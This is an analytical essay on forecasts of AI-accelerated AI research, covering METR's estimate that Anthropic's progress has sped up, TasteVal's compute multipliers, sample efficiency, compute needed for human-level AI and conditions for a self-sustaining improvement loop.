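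If a researcher's whole job consisted of equally long tasks like these, and agents completed 46% of them without using any human time, the researcher would have 54% of the work left and research would be at most 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as fast. The same calculation for March gives 1.3. The true gain from these tasks is probably smaller, because someone has to check the results and redo the failures. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the tasks they keep may be harder to automate.

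Longer tasks still need more supervision. In OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. This ratio measures activity, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

People who use AI tools also report larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median estimate was that they worked three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much the value of their work had increased were only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who writes three times as much code may write some of it for things that weren't worth doing before.

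The most direct evidence on elapsed time comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so one year brought about as much progress as two years had earlier.

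Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 if models from every company are included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

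METR is very unsure of that 80%, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Another possible cause is a change in how companies train models. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improve two to three times as fast as other models. A better training method can produce such an acceleration even if people do all the research.

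METR ruled out one explanation, faster growth in training compute, with some confidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The research cycle example implies that experiments will eventually limit progress, but Anthropic may not have reached that point.

### Can an inefficient learner automate research?

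Yarrow Bouchard argues that human-level AI is far off because nobody knows how to close the gap in sample efficiency. This is reasonable for AI that can learn any job as easily as a person can. If such AI requires an idea nobody has had, extrapolating from today's models won't tell us when it will arrive.

But the same ignorance makes it hard to be confident that it is far away. Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that current methods lack something fundamental, but expects training to become very cheap once somebody finds it. A commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that a new method can spread quickly. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers became central to training every leading model during 2025. If someone invented a more efficient learner, a large company might be able to scale it up within a year.

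AI companies also hope to automate research first and then have the automated researchers improve sample efficiency. Dwarkesh describes this as their plan but leaves open whether it can work. The plan requires only that companies can afford to give AI systems enough practice at research, even if the systems learn it less efficiently than people do.

Some kinds of research can be practiced quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models and human experts design experiments for eight machine learning problems. In an example written for the paper, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of web text from a pool of about 5 billion to train a small language model, and the score is how well that model predicts new text in nine languages. In the real tasks, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes.

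An average run by the best model cost $282, including chips and the AI's own output. Ten thousand runs would cost about $2.8 million, or 2% of the lowest estimate above of the chip rental for one 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run. A company could therefore give a model far more practice at small experiments than any person gets in a career, as DeepMind did with games of Go.

The clear score helps the models a lot, though. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave two models versions of four tasks that left out the exact scoring method and gave no scores along the way. The models' efficiency relative to the experts fell by about half. The experts had worked with scores available, so the comparison makes the models look worse than they were. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. Still, it fits the general pattern that models do best when they can check their ideas.

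Practice at full scale is much harder to get. A method that helps a small network may not help a large one, and a company can afford only a few of its largest runs each year. People also have few such runs to learn from, but they may learn more from each. So poor sample efficiency might leave AI systems very good at small experiments but much less reliable at predicting which results will hold up at full scale. Bouchard's argument seems strongest here, because AI research itself needs that ability.

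The commenter on the essay expects something in between, where larger models trained with current methods could reach a limited form of human-level AI but remain slow to learn deep skills. Such systems could do a great deal of ordinary work without causing a rapid takeoff.

### One gaming card, or a thousand

The third kind of forecast starts from the compute needed to train human-level AI. Byrnes estimates that one consumer gaming card would be enough, while the essay author estimates at least a thousand times as much compute. These estimates lead to different expectations about takeoff.

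A top gaming card can sustain around 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second in training. On Carlsmith's low estimate for the brain, 30 years of thinking takes 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which the card would need about three years to perform. The table compares this low estimate with Carlsmith's central estimate and with the essay's factor of a thousand, and sets the card's compute budget at three years of use.

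| Compute to train human-level AI | Time on one gaming card | Training runs possible with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (low estimate for a brain) | 3 years | 10,000 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (central estimate) | 300 years | 100 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (a thousand times the first row) | 3,000 years | 10 |

Byrnes's estimate therefore holds only if the brain's computation is near the bottom of the estimated range, or if a learning method can use less computation than a brain does. The commenter who expects a limited form of human-level AI also objects that the model might not fit in a graphics card's memory. A card with 32 gigabytes can hold about 64 billion weights at four bits each, while the brain has 100 trillion or more synapses.

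A large company could afford the training under either estimate. Even the last row is a tenth of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run, although the essay's figure is a minimum. The estimates differ in how many times the company could repeat the training. With 10,000 full runs, researchers could test thousands of variations on a human-level system and improve it very quickly. The number of experiments they could run would limit them much more if they had only ten. If Byrnes is right, a great many people outside the largest companies could also afford to train such a system.

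We can't tell from either estimate when anyone will find the missing method. If it works on a gaming card, testing candidates for it should take little compute too, and many researchers have had such cards for years. They haven't found it, which suggests either that the idea is hard to think of or that it takes more compute than Byrnes expects. But once someone finds it, the world will already have enough chips to use it widely. In the 2017 discussion of AlphaGo Zero, one participant said that people at MIRI already expected this.

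### Getting more from each experiment

The speed of research depends more on how much researchers learn from each experiment than on training compute. *TasteVal* measures this by comparing how much chip time models and people need to reach the same result. Each model or person has 40 hours on a single H100 and proposes experiments in words. The same AI coder runs all the experiments, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison.

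If the human expert reaches a final score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. The multiplier is more useful for forecasting takeoff than most ratios we have seen because it measures the resource that limited us in the research cycle.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best human attempt at each task, made by experts who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia and had been paid to read up on the subject beforehand.

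Suppose AI researchers think 100 times faster and also need 2.3 times less experimentation. The time for a cycle becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5}{2.3} \approx 0.222$$

so research goes about 4.5 times faster, compared with 1.98 times from faster thinking alone. Across the confidence interval, the result ranges from 2.3 to 8.4 times. This assumes that the multiplier applies to a laboratory's real experiments, which is doubtful. The tasks use one chip, give quick and reliable scores, and specify the problem in advance.

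The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But the quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can be right because progress on a task usually slows towards the end, so a somewhat better researcher can match the expert's final score much earlier without getting far beyond it. Forecasts that use the three-month figure are therefore about reaching known results sooner, and may be less informative about reaching better ones.

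Extra thinking may partly replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think more between experiments, it used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently, although the confidence interval includes the possibility of no improvement. Its total cost rose by 53%. The model made numerical predictions before running its experiments and stated in advance when it would give up on one. If this effect is real, the limit in the research cycle is less strict than the simple example suggests.

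### What a self-sustaining loop would take

Each improvement in AI makes research more productive, but further improvements become harder to find. Progress can sustain itself and lead to a runaway takeoff only if the gain in productivity is large enough to make up for the greater difficulty.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of this loop by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. The improvement that AI companies have reported so far comes to about 9%, which isn't enough. Better experiments add to this. The compute multiplier has recently doubled for every 4.6 points on the index, so each point adds

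$$\frac{\ln 2}{4.6} \approx 0.151$$

or about 15%, to the effective compute for experiments. In a fully automated laboratory, that would be enough to make progress self-sustaining for most plausible values of how much better researchers improve results. If a third of the budget still paid for human researchers, it would be enough for only the upper half of those values. Once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget as well, it wouldn't be enough for any of them.

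Another forecasting model, from the AI Futures Project, estimates the chance that better research judgment alone makes each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. With the recent trend from *TasteVal*, this chance rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for AI far beyond human ability moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations. The results depend on the trend continuing and applying to much larger experiments, and on AI improving as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments.

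### Are the gains coming from algorithms or compute?

The loop also depends on better algorithms contributing to progress. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These statements are compatible because researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms. They suggest that forecasters should focus more on the compute a company uses for experiments and less on the size of its final training run.

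Dwarkesh disagrees about where the gains come from. He thinks more and better data has driven most of the progress, and his reason is that competitors catch up quickly. A competitor can learn from a model's answers, but the answers don't reveal the training methods behind it. Part of this disagreement may be about words, because estimates of algorithmic progress often measure how much less compute it takes to reach the same ability, which would count better data as better algorithms. But whether the gains come from data or algorithms matters for recursive improvement, because an automated researcher can test a new algorithm with chips alone, while new data may require human experts or slow experience of the real world.

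Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capabilities index had risen steadily, and the company attributed one model's unusually high score to more compute and investment in the organisation.

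However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This and the October statement could both be true if progress was getting harder and AI assistance kept it from slowing down. The interview may also have covered newer work, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI did much of the work, not that it sped up progress. The October statement is more useful as evidence because it compares progress with an earlier trend.

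DeepMind's steady index and METR's result for Anthropic may reflect a real difference between the companies, but the two results come from different indices, and outsiders can't examine all the data behind either. As a partial remedy, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute among uses. Those figures would help outsiders estimate which parts of the research cycle have sped up.

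### The analogy with human evolution

Prior knowledge comes into the debate about takeoff through a comparison with human evolution. Yudkowsky argues that people differ from chimpanzees mainly by a modest improvement in brain design, which hugely increased what they could do. A modest improvement in an AI system's design might have a similar effect. Hanson attributes the human increase to people becoming able to accumulate knowledge through culture, a gain that could happen only once.

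In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) objects that the analogy mixes up two processes. Evolution changes genes a little in each generation, while a brain learns from an enormous number of experiences within one life. For most of the history of life, almost everything an animal had learned was lost when it died. Language and culture let people pass on much of what they learned, so knowledge could build up far faster than genes could change.

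Pope thinks AI development doesn't have that bottleneck. Training changes a network's weights directly, so it is more like lifetime learning than evolution. Language models also start with much of what people have written, and developers keep the data and methods from one model to the next. Pope concludes that we shouldn't expect AI to repeat the sudden jump people made when they began to accumulate culture.

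The objection is convincing, but a smaller bottleneck remains. What a model learns in context is lost when a session ends unless someone saves it or trains on it. If companies found a reliable way to keep and combine what millions of copies learn at work, AI systems could improve quickly for reasons like those Pope gives for people. Identical copies can also share changes to their weights, which human cultures can't do.

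Pope argues only that human evolution isn't evidence for a particular kind of sudden jump. He doesn't claim that fast takeoff is impossible. AI systems could still do AI research, or deliberately collect new data to improve their abilities.

Forecasts also use evolution to estimate how much compute finding the missing learning method might take. For one of her benchmarks, Cotra assumes that developers would have to repeat evolution's whole search, which would take about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, a million billion times as much as a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run. Because researchers don't search blindly and can study working brains and existing AI systems, the figure is better understood as a very cautious upper estimate than as a prediction.

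### Going beyond what people know

A language model starts from human knowledge, which might limit how far it can go. AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit by learning only from the rules of Go. Human text needn't limit language models either, at least where they can check their answers. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) notes how quickly AI is solving difficult open problems in mathematics, where nobody had written down the solutions for the models to copy.

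In AI research, models seem to depend more on existing ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by how original their methods were. Most used a known recipe or combined known parts. Some changed a part substantially, but none contained a new part. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs found no new parts either.

That doesn't show that people are more inventive under the same conditions. The human experts' submissions consisted of 20% known recipes, 72% combinations and 8% modified methods, so they didn't invent anything new either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to produce better results. Since the best model needed less chip time than the experts, a researcher can evidently do very well on these tasks without inventing anything.

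The models' main weakness may be in judging what is worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Hall and Myers found a similar weakness in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

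In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models research papers from up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the scientists' but were much worse at anticipating specific approaches. This test is somewhat unfair to an original researcher because a brilliant idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would score badly. *TASTE* has the same problem, since it treats researchers' preferences as the right answer.

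It would be better to judge a research direction by its results. Mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it is finished, but a new direction in AI research may take months of work and a large training run before anyone knows whether it was a good choice. A company gets only a handful of such results each year. To improve at this part of research, AI systems would have to learn from very few examples, predict the results from small experiments, or rely on people to choose the problems.
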